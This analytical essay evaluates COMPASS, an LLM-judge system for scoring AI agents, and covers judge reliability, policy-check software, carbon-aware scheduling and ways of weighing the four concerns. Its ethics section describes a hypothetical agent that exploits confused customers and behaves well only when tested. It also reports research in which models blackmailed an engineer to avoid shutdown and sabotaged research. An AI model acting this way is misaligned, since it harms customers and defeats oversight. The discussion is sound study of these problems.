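A judge can be consistent without being accurate. Tiwari had two open models, each about the size of Mistral-7B, mark 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100. One model gave the same mark all three times for 97.3% of answers and the other for 92.3%. But their marks had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average marks of nine people, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The nine people's marks had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. Both models marked too high, one by an average of 23 points. The questions covered facts, maths, reasoning and writing rather than law, so this is indirect evidence about COMPASS, but it casts doubt on judges of that size.

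Larger models have done much better on the AI Act itself. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) contains 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems, including some for hiring and credit scoring. Three people with legal training rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply with a particular article. Ten models then did the same. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the human median for all but seven extracts. Its agreement with that median was 0.863, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

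This is the strongest support for the idea behind COMPASS, though the conditions were favourable. Each model received the text of the relevant article, which COMPASS's summaries may leave out. A language model wrote the extracts and planned the violations, so the violations may have been easier to find than those in a real company's files. Some models were also too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini rated 54.2% of the extracts above the experts' median and 1.7% below it. When the researchers told another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh, it became less lenient but agreed less with the experts overall.

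The experts did not always agree with one another either. Their agreement was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues describe as moderate, and on one credit-scoring extract their three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. The median of three ratings is less affected by one expert's unusual judgement, so a model can match it more closely than the experts match each other without knowing the law better than they do.

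Newer and stronger models did worse on a subtler task. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to grade legal analyses of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They compared the grades with those of three senior law students. The models' grades for how thoroughly the analyses covered each legal step had correlations of 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. The models agreed with each other more than the students did, so agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right.

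These correlations probably understate the judges' ability. Nearly all the analyses were fairly good, and when grades fall in a narrow range, small disagreements greatly reduce a correlation. The models and the students ranked the three prompting methods in the same order. They also agreed at least 96% of the time on whether a required step was present. Together with the AI Act results, this suggests that a strong model can often detect a missing safeguard or an obvious breach, but has more trouble grading cases of similar quality. COMPASS encourages its judge to use scores as fine as 0.53, which requires the kind of distinction these judges make poorly.

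Giving an LLM judge the correct answer to compare against helps, but not always. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge model that had the official answers to questions about legislation agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's replies. It wrongly accepted 0.9% and wrongly rejected 10.8%, an acceptable balance if a person reviews the rejections. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o marked long written answers to an exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it still gave higher marks than the examiners and overlooked many of the weaknesses they had found. Software that checks an agent's proposed action usually has no official answer to compare it with.

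The judge also has to assess text that another model wrote, such as an agent's explanation of why a refund is lawful. On German legal problems, *BenGER* (2026) found that a model's grades fell within the range of disagreement among human graders, who differed by an average of 23.9 points on the same answer. But the model did worse on answers from language models than on answers from people. Its correlation with human grades on whether the legal result was correct dropped from 0.76 for people's answers to 0.62 for language models' answers.

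A model's ethical verdict can change even when the facts stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 personal conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the models judged the same text again, they changed between 4% and 13% of their verdicts, depending on the model. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. Changing the form of the request had a similar effect in a smaller test. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%.

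The models in that study were released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be steadier. However, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four early reasoning models, and the longer reasoning that newer models use did not solve the problem. Verdicts were least stable when the models had first blamed nobody or everybody, which can easily happen in a dispute between a retailer and a customer. If the agent describes its plan in the first person and another program describes it in the third, the ethics score might differ for that reason alone.

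Judges also disagree with each other. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that one judge repeated its verdict 86% of the time at a somewhat higher temperature than COMPASS uses, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. Agreement is especially weak on cultural sensitivity, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, and it varies with the language of the text. A retailer with customers in Belgium should therefore test its judge in Dutch and French.

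### When fixed rules work better

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) built software that turns a written company policy into fixed rules, which always give the same answer to the same facts, and blocks any action that breaks them. They tested it on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. Without the rules, 66.3% of an airline agent's changes to bookings and other records violated the policy, compared with 2.6% with them. For a retail agent, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%.

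Each decision took microseconds. When the researchers rebuilt another team's design, in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each change, the average running time rose by 74%.

These figures favour fixed rules somewhat, because they count only violations of clauses the researchers managed to express as rules. They also depend on a strict reading of when the customer must confirm an action. Under a looser reading, the airline agent's violation rate without the rules was 36.8%, and the rules still cut it by a factor of 14.

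Fixed rules can be wrong. Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft the rules, and their software found structural defects in 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail ones. One draft blocked every action until the agent had identified the customer, including the two lookups needed to identify them, so the agent could never act. The software detects such defects by comparing each rule with the tools it governs, before the agent deals with any customers. A judge's prompt is much harder to inspect this way.

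Software checks work best for policies that can be decided from recorded facts. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a small set of checks before each action raised the share of airline tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed correctly from 29.6% to 42.0%. As Koch argued, such checks cannot settle requirements that need interpretation. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that software can compare only existing fields, so it cannot confirm that a human review took place if nobody recorded it.

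*PolicyGuard* (2026) argues for model judgement on similar grounds. Automatically generated code that has no access to the conversation cannot check whether the agent followed the right process with the customer. A programmer could give the code access, but the code would still have to recognise a reply such as "fine, go ahead then" as consent.

### Combining rules with a judge

*Think Before You Act*, from October 2026, describes a system called JevAct that uses both methods. Code checks the facts in the records, such as dates and amounts. A model then answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel the booking. The model returns a probability for each answer instead of writing an explanation, and the system counts an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5% or less. If a check fails, the agent gets feedback and can revise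 its action.

The researchers tested each part separately on 50 airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Check before an action | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Model questions only | 57% |
| Code and model questions | 72% |
| Agent told to reconsider every change once | 50% |

Code accounted for most of the improvement. The placebo in the last row shows that GPT-4.1 did not improve merely because it had a second chance. Asking another agent, gpt-oss-120b, to reconsider every change worked as well as the full system. Each version in the table ran only once, and the gap between 68% and 72% is only two tasks.

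JevAct also missed many errors. In a separate set of 101 incorrect actions, 42 broke none of the rules its questions checked, because the questions covered the company's policy and not what the customer wanted. A refund agent could obey every rule and still refund the wrong order. If the original action and the first revision both fail, JevAct lets the second revision through without another check. This prevents the agent from getting stuck, but for payments the retailer should send the case to a clerk instead.

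COMPASS asks its judge broad questions, such as how sovereign a whole solution is. For a refund agent, it would make more sense to settle what it can from records and ask the judge only about the rest:

| Concern | What software can check from records | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Whether a supplier is approved, and where it stores data | Whether a web search reveals who the customer is |
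| Carbon | Tokens used, energy per token and the grid's carbon intensity | Whether a longer investigation is worth the electricity |
| Compliance | Whether a clerk approved a refund above €100 | Whether a refusal explains its reasons clearly |
| Ethics | Whether similar customers waited equally long | Whether the agent is pressuring someone to drop a claim |

With this division, an employee could enter Gemini's country of origin once in a list of suppliers and a colleague could check it, so no language model would have to work it out. The carbon score would become a calculation, and if wrong energy figures made it wrong, the retailer could see why.

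### The energy that the checks use

Although COMPASS has a carbon sub-agent, Dessureault and colleagues do not measure the energy COMPASS uses to make its judgements. Each request needs four extra model runs, plus any that summarise the documents. With a small judge model, these runs may add very little. The formula by Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues gives about 138 joules for a model of similar size to handle a request with 5,000 fresh tokens and a short reply. Four such requests would use about 0.15 Wh, less than 1% of the 21 Wh estimated earlier for the whole refund. Longer explanations would use more.

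With a large judge, a check that reads 5,000 fresh tokens and writes 200 would use about 11 Wh, according to the price-based estimates that Yan and colleagues used for GPT-5.4. Checking one payment on all four concerns would use 44 Wh, twice as much as the refund. If the software also checked the email to the customer, the total would double. These estimates may be far off, but the comparison uses the same method for the refund and its checks.

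The retailer therefore has to choose between large models, which have the better record on the AI Act, and small ones, which use less energy. Asking narrow questions may make a small model good enough. In the airline tests in *Think Before You Act*, a 27-billion-parameter model answering JevAct's questions cost an estimated $0.0017 per task, against $0.0231 for GPT-4.1 in the same role. The agent completed 72% of its tasks with the smaller judge and 67% with GPT-4.1. Cost is only a rough guide to energy use, but with a gap of almost 14 times, the smaller model probably used less electricity too. The retailer can save more by checking only the actions that matter, such as payments and messages, and skipping the check when the agent reads the retailer's returns policy.

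### A test that would settle the question

A convincing test needs correct answers to check against, actions from working agents and many more than ten cases per concern. At the usual 95% confidence level, a judge that got all ten cases right could still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

Researchers could collect 400 proposed actions for each concern from refund and recruitment agents, choosing them so that about half are violations. With 200 violations per concern, they would have a good chance of detecting a fall in the software's miss rate from 20% to 10%. They could label most of the sovereignty and carbon actions using contracts, server locations and electricity meters. For compliance and ethics, three experts would label each action independently, without seeing the software's scores. That makes 2,400 judgements, or 200 hours at five minutes each.

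The researchers would then run several versions of the check on the same actions:

| Version | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | How much software can do without a judge |
| Judge without documents | What the model already knows |
| Judge with a general summary | Whether COMPASS's method helps |
| Judge with the relevant passages | Whether better retrieval helps more |
| Judge with an irrelevant text of the same length | Whether any long document changes the scores |
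| Fixed rules, then a judge with the relevant passages | Whether the combination is worth its cost |

The COMPASS test most needed a comparison in which the judge received irrelevant text. If a tax manual lowered the judge's compliance scores as much as the AI Act did, the Act's content would not explain the fall. Each version of the judge should also score every action five times, and again after someone rewords the description without changing the facts.

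Overall agreement with the experts would be a misleading measure. If only 1% of real refunds break a rule, software that approves everything agrees with the experts 99% of the time. The researchers should count missed violations and wrongly blocked actions separately. Suppose a judge catches 90% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of proper refunds. Out of 10,000 refunds, 100 of which break a rule, it would stop 90 bad refunds and 495 good ones. About five out of six alerts would be false, and a clerk would soon start to ignore them.

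The researchers would have to define success before the test. For compliance, a reasonable standard is that the judge and fixed rules together catch clearly more violations than the rules alone, without blocking more than an agreed share of proper actions. The judge should also disagree with the experts no more than they disagree with each other. On ethics, the experts may disagree so often that their majority view is a poor standard. In that case, the judge might still be useful for finding cases that people should discuss, but not for blocking actions by itself.

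If a version passed, the last step would be a trial with a working agent, because an agent may respond to a blocked action by trying something worse. The retailer could randomly assign complaints to an agent with the check, an agent without it, and an agent that only has to reconsider each payment. It would then compare wrong payments, wrong refusals, delays and the electricity used per correctly settled complaint, including that used by the checks.

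## What should happen when sovereignty, carbon and legal compliance conflict?

The cleanest electricity may be in a country where a company cannot or will not send its agent's data. In 2025, the average carbon intensity of electricity was 174 g/kWh in Great Britain and 68 g/kWh in Finland. A British retailer could therefore cut its refund agent's emissions by about 61% by moving the work from Great Britain to Finland, but the data would have to leave the country. A Belgian retailer that keeps the work in the EU avoids this conflict because it can use a data centre in Finland.

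The British retailer probably chose to keep its personal data in Britain. UK law generally allows companies to send such data to EU countries, so the restriction would usually come from a contract or an internal policy. The retailer can reconsider its policy if the carbon saving is large enough, but it would have to keep the data in Britain if a law forbade the transfer.

Running one refund agent in Finland instead of Great Britain saves little carbon. At the earlier estimate of 21 Wh, a refund emits about 3.7 g in Great Britain and 1.4 g in Finland. Over 100,000 refunds the difference is about 220 kg, roughly what a car emits over 850 km at the rate Yan and colleagues use. A bank or ministry with thousands of agents could save more, and often has more sensitive data to protect.

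### How much carbon can a company save under location limits?

In *A User-centric Kubernetes-based Architecture for Green Cloud Computing*, Zanotto, Vicentini and colleagues (2025) built a scheduler that removes every region the user's policy forbids, then picks the remaining region and start time with the lowest forecast emissions. They tested it in simulation on ordinary cloud jobs lasting 6 to 24 hours. One policy allowed only eight EU regions, including Ireland, central Sweden, France and Poland.

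With at most five jobs running at once in each region, the scheduler cut emissions by nearly 50% compared with sending jobs to each region in turn. With a limit of 50, it cut them by up to 90%, because nearly all the jobs went to the region with the cleanest grid. Zanotto and colleagues warn that a real data centre may not have room for so many jobs. The comparison also makes the savings look larger than most companies would see, since few spread their work evenly across eight countries. A company that already ran everything in France would save much less.

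The "GDPR" policy is stricter than the GDPR itself, which allows transfers outside the EU with suitable safeguards. A company that mistakes its own preference for a legal duty may rule out clean grids unnecessarily.

A refund agent has to answer straight away, so its operator can choose where it runs but not when. Topcu, Cim and colleagues simulated this kind of work in *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026). Their best scheduler cut emissions by up to 60% compared with using each data centre in turn, and on average 3% of requests missed their response-time targets. The savings shrank when the servers were busy. For a small model under heavy load, putting the same number of machines in half as many data centres also reduced the saving, from about 29% to 23%.

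Location rules also leave a scheduler with fewer data centres to choose from, although Topcu and colleagues did not model any particular law. The saving also depends on how much the grids differ. Under heavy load, the saving for the small model ranged from 13% at hours when the grids were most alike to 39% when they differed most. They tested only single requests, so the results do not account for the cached text that an agent may lose if it moves partway through a task.

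Some studies leave out location rules. *Spatio-Temporal Shifting to Reduce Carbon, Water, and Land-Use Footprints of Cloud Workloads* (2025), for example, assumes that work can go anywhere, and many of its simulated moves cross continents. Its estimated savings from moving work are therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) suggests a simple correction, which is to restrict each task to the data centres that the law allows before looking for the cleanest one.

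A company can probably get most of the carbon savings without repeatedly moving its agents. Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, cites *On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting* (2023) for the finding that simple ways of moving work capture most of the possible savings. Staying in one clean, permitted location also makes it easier to know where the data is.

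A company can sometimes avoid the conflict. If a report can wait, the agent can produce it when the local grid is cleaner, without moving the data. The British retailer could also keep processing refunds in Britain and match the emissions of doing so in Finland by using 61% less energy per refund. That is a large reduction, but replacing a team of four agents with one might achieve it.

### Four rules for choosing

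Suppose the Belgian retailer has three ways to run its agent, and someone has scored each from 0 to 1 on the four concerns. The scores are invented:

| Option | Sovereignty | Carbon | Compliance | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A:** European model on the retailer's own, mostly idle server | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **B:** American model in a Finnish data centre | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| **C:** European model on a European cloud that uses American technology | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

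Four common decision rules give different answers:

| Rule | How it works | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Multiply each score by a weight and add the results | With equal weights, A and B tie at 0.65, and C gets 0.60 |
| Floors, then weights | Reject any option below a minimum on any concern, then average the rest | With a floor of 0.5, only C remains |
| Weakest score | Compare the options by their lowest scores | C (0.6), ahead of B (0.4) and A (0.3) |
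| Strict priority | Compare the most important concern first, and use the next only to break a tie | A if sovereignty or compliance comes first, B if carbon does |

Changing the weights can break the tie between A and B, but it can never make C the sole winner. The averages of A's and B's scores on the four concerns are 0.65, 0.6, 0.75 and 0.6, each at least as high as C's score, so either A or B will do at least as well as C under any weights. A retailer that prefers C because it has no serious weakness needs a different rule.

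Floors express that preference directly, but the result depends heavily on where the retailer sets them:

| Floor on every concern | Options that pass | Choice with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or lower | A, B and C | A and B tie |
| Above 0.3, up to 0.4 | B and C | B |
| Above 0.4, up to 0.6 | C | C |
| Above 0.6 | None | None |

The retailer can set a different floor for each concern. It might require 0.5 for sovereignty but only 0.3 for carbon, in which case A and C would pass and A would win.

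Ranking by the weakest score also favours C, but it ignores each option's other scores. An option with 0.61 on all four concerns would beat one with 0.6 on carbon and perfect scores on the rest. Strict priority lets a small difference on one concern override a large difference on another. If compliance comes first, A beats B because it scores 0.1 higher on compliance, even though B scores far better on carbon.

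Floors followed by weights seems the best of the four for most companies. It prevents a serious failure on one concern without ignoring the others. But the retailer has to justify each floor, and an option just below a floor may be barely worse than one just above it.

### What can a 5% environmental weight change?

The EU's Cloud Sovereignty Framework uses floors followed by weights, with the minimum SEAL grade as the floor.

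Environmental sustainability has a weight of 5%, so full marks on it add 5 points out of 100, as much as a quarter of the marks on supply chain. Those 5 points can decide a close contest. If one provider earns 72 points on the other seven objectives and 1 on sustainability, a rival that earns 69 on the others and all 5 on sustainability wins by 74 to 73. If a provider trails by more than 5 points on the other objectives, even full environmental marks can't close the gap.

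Cleaner electricity alone would change even less. Low-carbon power is one of four environmental factors that the European Commission lists, alongside energy efficiency, hardware reuse and emissions disclosure. If the four counted equally, the source of a provider's power would be worth at most 1.25 points of the sovereignty score. That score is only part of a tender's quality score, so the effect on the final result would be smaller still.

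The tender's environmental minimum does not make up for the low weight given to environmental criteria. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* requires only a "documented and transparent approach" for SEAL-2, the minimum level, so a provider with high emissions can pass if it keeps good records.

The European Commission says buyers can change the points for each answer, but a buyer that cares about emissions would do better to set a separate limit on the carbon intensity of electricity. For example, a maximum of 100 g/kWh would allow average Finnish electricity and exclude average British electricity, but fewer providers could then compete.

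### COMPASS's thresholds

The final stage planned for *COMPASS* would apply much the same combination to individual actions, although its weights and thresholds are still undecided. The paper gives local data centres and models that use more energy as an example of how the concerns can conflict.

The published test scores show that the result of applying such thresholds could depend on whether the judge has reference documents. The paper's charts combine the fifth case from each of the four sets. The judge scored this combination 0.50 on every concern without reference documents, but its compliance score fell to 0.25 with them. A floor of 0.5 would therefore allow the plan when the judge had no documents and block the same plan when it did.

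If the other cases with matching numbers also belong together, a floor of 0.5 would allow only the fifth case without documents and only the sixth with them. A floor of 0.55 would block all ten, with or without documents. Choosing a floor requires knowing what the scores mean, and COMPASS still lacks the comparison with human judgements needed to establish that.

The European framework has an advantage here. Its floors describe what a provider must be able to do, and officials check the evidence once per tender. A runtime check would require a similar judgement every time an agent acted, with much less time and information.

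### Should legal compliance have a score?

A weighted average can let an unlawful option win. An option with 0 for compliance and perfect scores on the other three concerns would average 0.75, well ahead of A, B and C. Increasing the weight on compliance would make this less likely, but a large enough advantage elsewhere could still outweigh it. Cruzes argues that a penalty in a formula cannot enforce a legal or physical limit, so software should remove any option that exceeds one.

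This objection holds where the law is clear. The retailer should exclude unlawful options before it scores anything, so that no one can offset a forbidden transfer with clean electricity. Cruzes would treat carbon limits the same way, but no EU rule currently caps an agent's emissions, so any carbon limit on the refund agent would be the retailer's own.

The law is often unclear, though. A lawyer may think a transfer is probably lawful but be unable to promise that a court would agree. Companies routinely accept some legal risk like this, and excluding every doubtful option could leave no options. A compliance score can still be useful for comparing options that appear lawful, as long as everyone understands what it measures. A score of 0.8 could mean an 80% chance that a court would approve, which the retailer could accept, or a definite but minor breach, which it should reject.

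### Who should choose the weights?

Nobody can calculate how much carbon a unit of sovereignty is worth. People with different interests will weigh the two differently, as the reaction to the European proposals shows.

PPC Land's *EU's cloud sovereignty plan gives more points to efficiency than independence* reports the entrepreneur Arnaud Bertrand's objection that supply chain counts for 20% of the cloud score and legal independence for only 10%. A provider subject to American surveillance law could therefore beat a European one with weaker technology. The floor partly addresses this criticism, because a provider that fails on law cannot win. But a provider can reach SEAL-2 on law by isolating its European business in a separate entity, and its technology can then earn more points than a rival's independence.

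Others want the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act to pay more attention to the environment. The telecoms industry body Connect Europe (2026) asks for "greater weight for sustainability, based on achievable criteria". The University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026) reports that researchers at its Institute for Information Law are concerned about the proposal's limited attention to sustainability and the rapid growth of data centres.

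CISPE's *No Such Thing as “75% Sovereign”* (2025) argues against averaging because a service is either sovereign or not, and an average of averages can hide inconvenient facts. CISPE, a trade body for European cloud companies, has a commercial interest, since many of its members compete with the American companies it fears will score well. The criticism of averages is sound, but a yes-or-no label would also hide a lot, such as whether a service depends on foreign chips or engineers. CISPE is developing two labels, one for sovereign services and another for services that are merely resilient.

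Publishing the weights in advance, as the Commission did, stops a buyer from adjusting them later to favour a preferred supplier and gives critics something specific to dispute, though the weights may still be wrong. But bidders can exploit published weights by improving whatever earns points most cheaply, so a buyer should publish its minimum requirements too.

A sensitivity test shows whether the disagreement matters. The retailer recalculates the result with other reasonable weights and sees whether the winner changes:

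| Weights (sovereignty, carbon, compliance, ethics) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.600 |
| 30%, 20%, 25%, 25% | 0.680 | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| 20%, 30%, 25%, 25% | 0.620 | 0.675 | 0.600 |

Shifting five percentage points of weight between sovereignty and carbon changes which option wins, so the retailer should not present either A or B as objectively better. If A had won in all three rows, the disagreement over these weights would not have affected the choice.

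### Are the scores comparable?

A carbon score of 0.6 and an ethics score of 0.6 may have nothing in common except the number. Even for carbon, which has a natural unit, the score depends on how someone converts grams into points. One simple formula is:

carbon score = 1 − carbon intensity ÷ worst value on the scale

If the worst value is set to California's average of 208 g/kWh, Great Britain scores 0.16 and Finland 0.67. If it is set to 820 g/kWh, the median for coal power that Topcu and colleagues cite, they score 0.79 and 0.92. Changing the worst value alone shrinks the gap between the two grids from 0.51 to 0.13.

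Suppose that staying in Britain scores 0.3 higher on sovereignty, the other scores apart from carbon are equal, and each concern has a weight of 25%. Britain then gains 0.075 from sovereignty. Finland's carbon advantage is 0.127 on the first scale, so Finland wins, but only 0.032 on the second, so Britain wins. Readers who were given the weights but not the scales could not see why the result changed.

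The four rules differ in how much they require scores on different concerns to be comparable. A weighted average requires knowing how much a point on one scale is worth on another. Ranking by the weakest score requires judging that, say, 0.4 on sovereignty is worse than 0.5 on carbon. Strict priority requires only an order within each concern. Floors require only a sensible pass mark for each concern, but the retailer must again compare points across scales when it averages the scores of the options that pass.

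Natural units, such as kilograms of emissions, are better than scores where they exist. The British retailer's manager can consider whether keeping customer data in the country is worth an extra 220 kg of emissions for every 100,000 refunds. That question is easier to answer than whether 0.3 of sovereignty is worth 0.51 of carbon. Ethics has no natural unit, so the manager should read the reasons behind an ethics score before relying on it.

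### When a person should decide

A retailer should treat a result as close if a plausible scoring error could change it. COMPASS's judge often changed a score by 0.25 when it received a document. With equal weights, a 0.25 change on one concern moves the average by 0.0625. The gap between C and the other two options is 0.05, so the retailer could not rely on such a judge's scores to choose among the three.

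*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), an earlier paper by Cruzes, describes what software could do when no option satisfies every limit. The software reports which limits conflict and, rather than choosing the least bad option itself, passes the decision to a human operator, who can relax some limits or rank them. The retailer would need to mark which limits the operator may relax. For example, the operator could raise the company's own carbon limit but could not waive the GDPR.

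A person also has to weigh the concerns, and may do so less consistently than a formula. Managers should therefore record their reasons and check them against earlier decisions. They should also make decisions that cover many cases at once. A manager can spend an afternoon choosing where the refund agent runs, because that choice covers thousands of refunds. If a clerk instead had to balance sovereignty against carbon for every refund, the clerk would soon approve whatever the software suggested.

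If no option passes and the retailer won't relax any of its own limits, it can redesign the agent to use less energy or send less data abroad. Until then, a clerk can handle the refunds.

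## What do these frameworks leave unresolved about ethics?

Suppose the Belgian retailer has dealt with sovereignty, energy and the law. Its refund agent runs a European model on a busy server in Belgium and uses little electricity. It tells customers that it is an AI and handles their data lawfully. The retailer lets the agent pay up to €40 as a goodwill gesture when a kettle breaks after the legal guarantee has expired. Customers are not entitled to this money, and the retailer has told the agent to keep the cost down.

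The agent has learned from its memory of earlier conversations that confused customers accept whatever it offers. It now pays confident customers €40 and gives confused ones a €10 voucher. If 300 out of 1,000 customers are confused, this saves the retailer €9,000. Every message is polite and accurate. A real agent that behaved like this might break rules on unfair commercial practices or discrimination, but in this example the retailer's lawyers have checked and found no breach.

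Many people would still call this exploitation, and it could have come about in different ways. Perhaps nobody decided that confused customers should get the same offers as everyone else. Perhaps the retailer did decide that and instructed the agent accordingly, but the agent doesn't follow the instructions. Or perhaps the agent treated everyone equally whenever it was tested, so the retailer doesn't know there is a problem. Choosing an agent's values, getting the agent to follow them and knowing whether it does are separate problems, and solving one may not help with the others. For example, a careful audit can confirm that an agent reliably follows its policy even when the policy is bad.

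### Whose values should the agent follow?

*COMPASS* assumes that what people find acceptable varies between regions and cultures, so it uses the reference documents it gives its judge to tailor assessments to the place where an agent works. For ethics, the reference document was the Montreal Declaration, which the Université de Montréal launched in 2018 after consulting citizens and experts.

The Declaration sets out ten principles, among them well-being, autonomy, privacy and equity. It doesn't rank them, and it allows for one to matter more than another in a particular case. Equity seems to favour paying confused customers the same as confident ones. But the retailer's manager could reply that shops have always given better deals to people who haggle, and that customers who accept a voucher are exercising their autonomy. The Declaration doesn't settle this argument, so a judge that consults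 it still has to supply most of the answer itself. This may partly explain why the document left most of COMPASS's ethics scores unchanged.

The main attraction of a local document is legitimacy. People who have to deal with agents should have some say in how agents behave. Montrealers had some say in this document, but a retailer that used it in Brussels would be applying priorities that Belgians had no say in. Some questions, such as how formally to address a customer or whether to expect bargaining, also have different good answers in different places.

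Local values can be unjust, though. If most people in a region thought that shops owed less to immigrants who spoke the language badly, an agent that followed regional values would pay those customers less. Human rights exist partly to protect people from such majorities. The Declaration originated in Quebec, but it is concerned with the well-being of all sentient beings.

People within a region also disagree. Belgian pensioners, shopkeepers and consumer groups would probably give different answers about the voucher, and no document can represent all of them equally. COMPASS does not say how to choose between them. It describes the reference documents in one place as reflecting the region's values and in another as reflecting "user-defined values". The user here is the company that installs the software, so the retailer would choose the document used to judge whether its own €9,000 saving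 is acceptable.

A sensible compromise would set some minimum protections everywhere and leave the rest to local choice. One could be a rule against using a customer's confusion against them. People would then argue about which protections to include. Human rights treaties help with discrimination and privacy but offer little guidance on vouchers. For questions like that, the retailer could ask a panel of its customers, including older people and people using their second language. A panel would lack the authority of a public declaration, but it would at least include the people the policy affects.

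### Who has authority over the model's values?

By the time the retailer chooses a document, the model's developer has already trained it to behave in certain ways. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long text describing the behavior they aim for.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) reorganised the company's framework, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. If the refund agent ran on an OpenAI model, the retailer would be the developer and the customer the user, so the confused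 customer would have the least authority of the three.

The Spec also limits what the model may do on its own initiative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should point out consequences a person may have overlooked, then let them decide. The same approach applies to instructions from developers and OpenAI itself. On this reading, the agent should not secretly pay confused customers €40. It could warn the retailer that its cost target leads to worse offers for them, but the warning helps only if the retailer listens.

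Other parts of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) might protect the customer. It treats human safety and human rights as paramount, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines are unchanged. The value of care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. It is debatable whether a truthful offer of €10 violates any of this, and the Spec's examples may not help much. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so do not show the model what to do in difficult cases.

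The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on the model's own judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and apply them, and Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. Claude may refuse a request it considers seriously wrong, even one from Anthropic. But it may not deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it, and the constitution generally ranks this kind of safety above Claude's other ethical judgements. Businesses may restrict what Claude does for their customers but may not turn it against those customers' basic interests. That rule comes closest to covering the voucher case, though the retailer could argue that an unexpected €10 is in anyone's interest.

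The two texts therefore differ most when an instruction seems wrong. OpenAI leaves more authority with the people who give instructions. They can change their minds, and others can hold them responsible, whereas nobody chose the model to make moral decisions. Anthropic gives the model more room to refuse, which could matter to a customer who has no one else in the conversation to take their side. The difference may be smaller in practice, because both companies want models to accept human correction.

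Both companies also write their own texts. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", but Belgian customers have no vote on either company's text.

Downloading a model does not solve this, because a company that runs one on its own server controls the files but has much less control over the model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a set of intended values before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models that then received identical training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first. A retailer that downloads a European model and trains it further on examples of fair refunds may therefore get results that depend on earlier training it knows nothing about.

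### Does training in good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Writing down values does not ensure that a model follows them. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports OpenAI's acknowledgement that its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec. In tests against the Spec, OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests cover personality and tone as well as harm, so the failure rates do not show how often a model mistreats people.

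Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a more serious failure in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic had found that models sometimes did terrible things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was that Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools, which worked for a chatbot but did not prepare the model to act as an agent.

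They tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, and measured how often it misbehaved in tests involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics and values | About 3% |
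| A much smaller set in which the AI advises people on *their* ethical dilemmas | About the same improvement |

The advice examples are the most interesting result because they differ so much from the tests. A person faces the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice, without using any tools. Training on these examples also gave the best results on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

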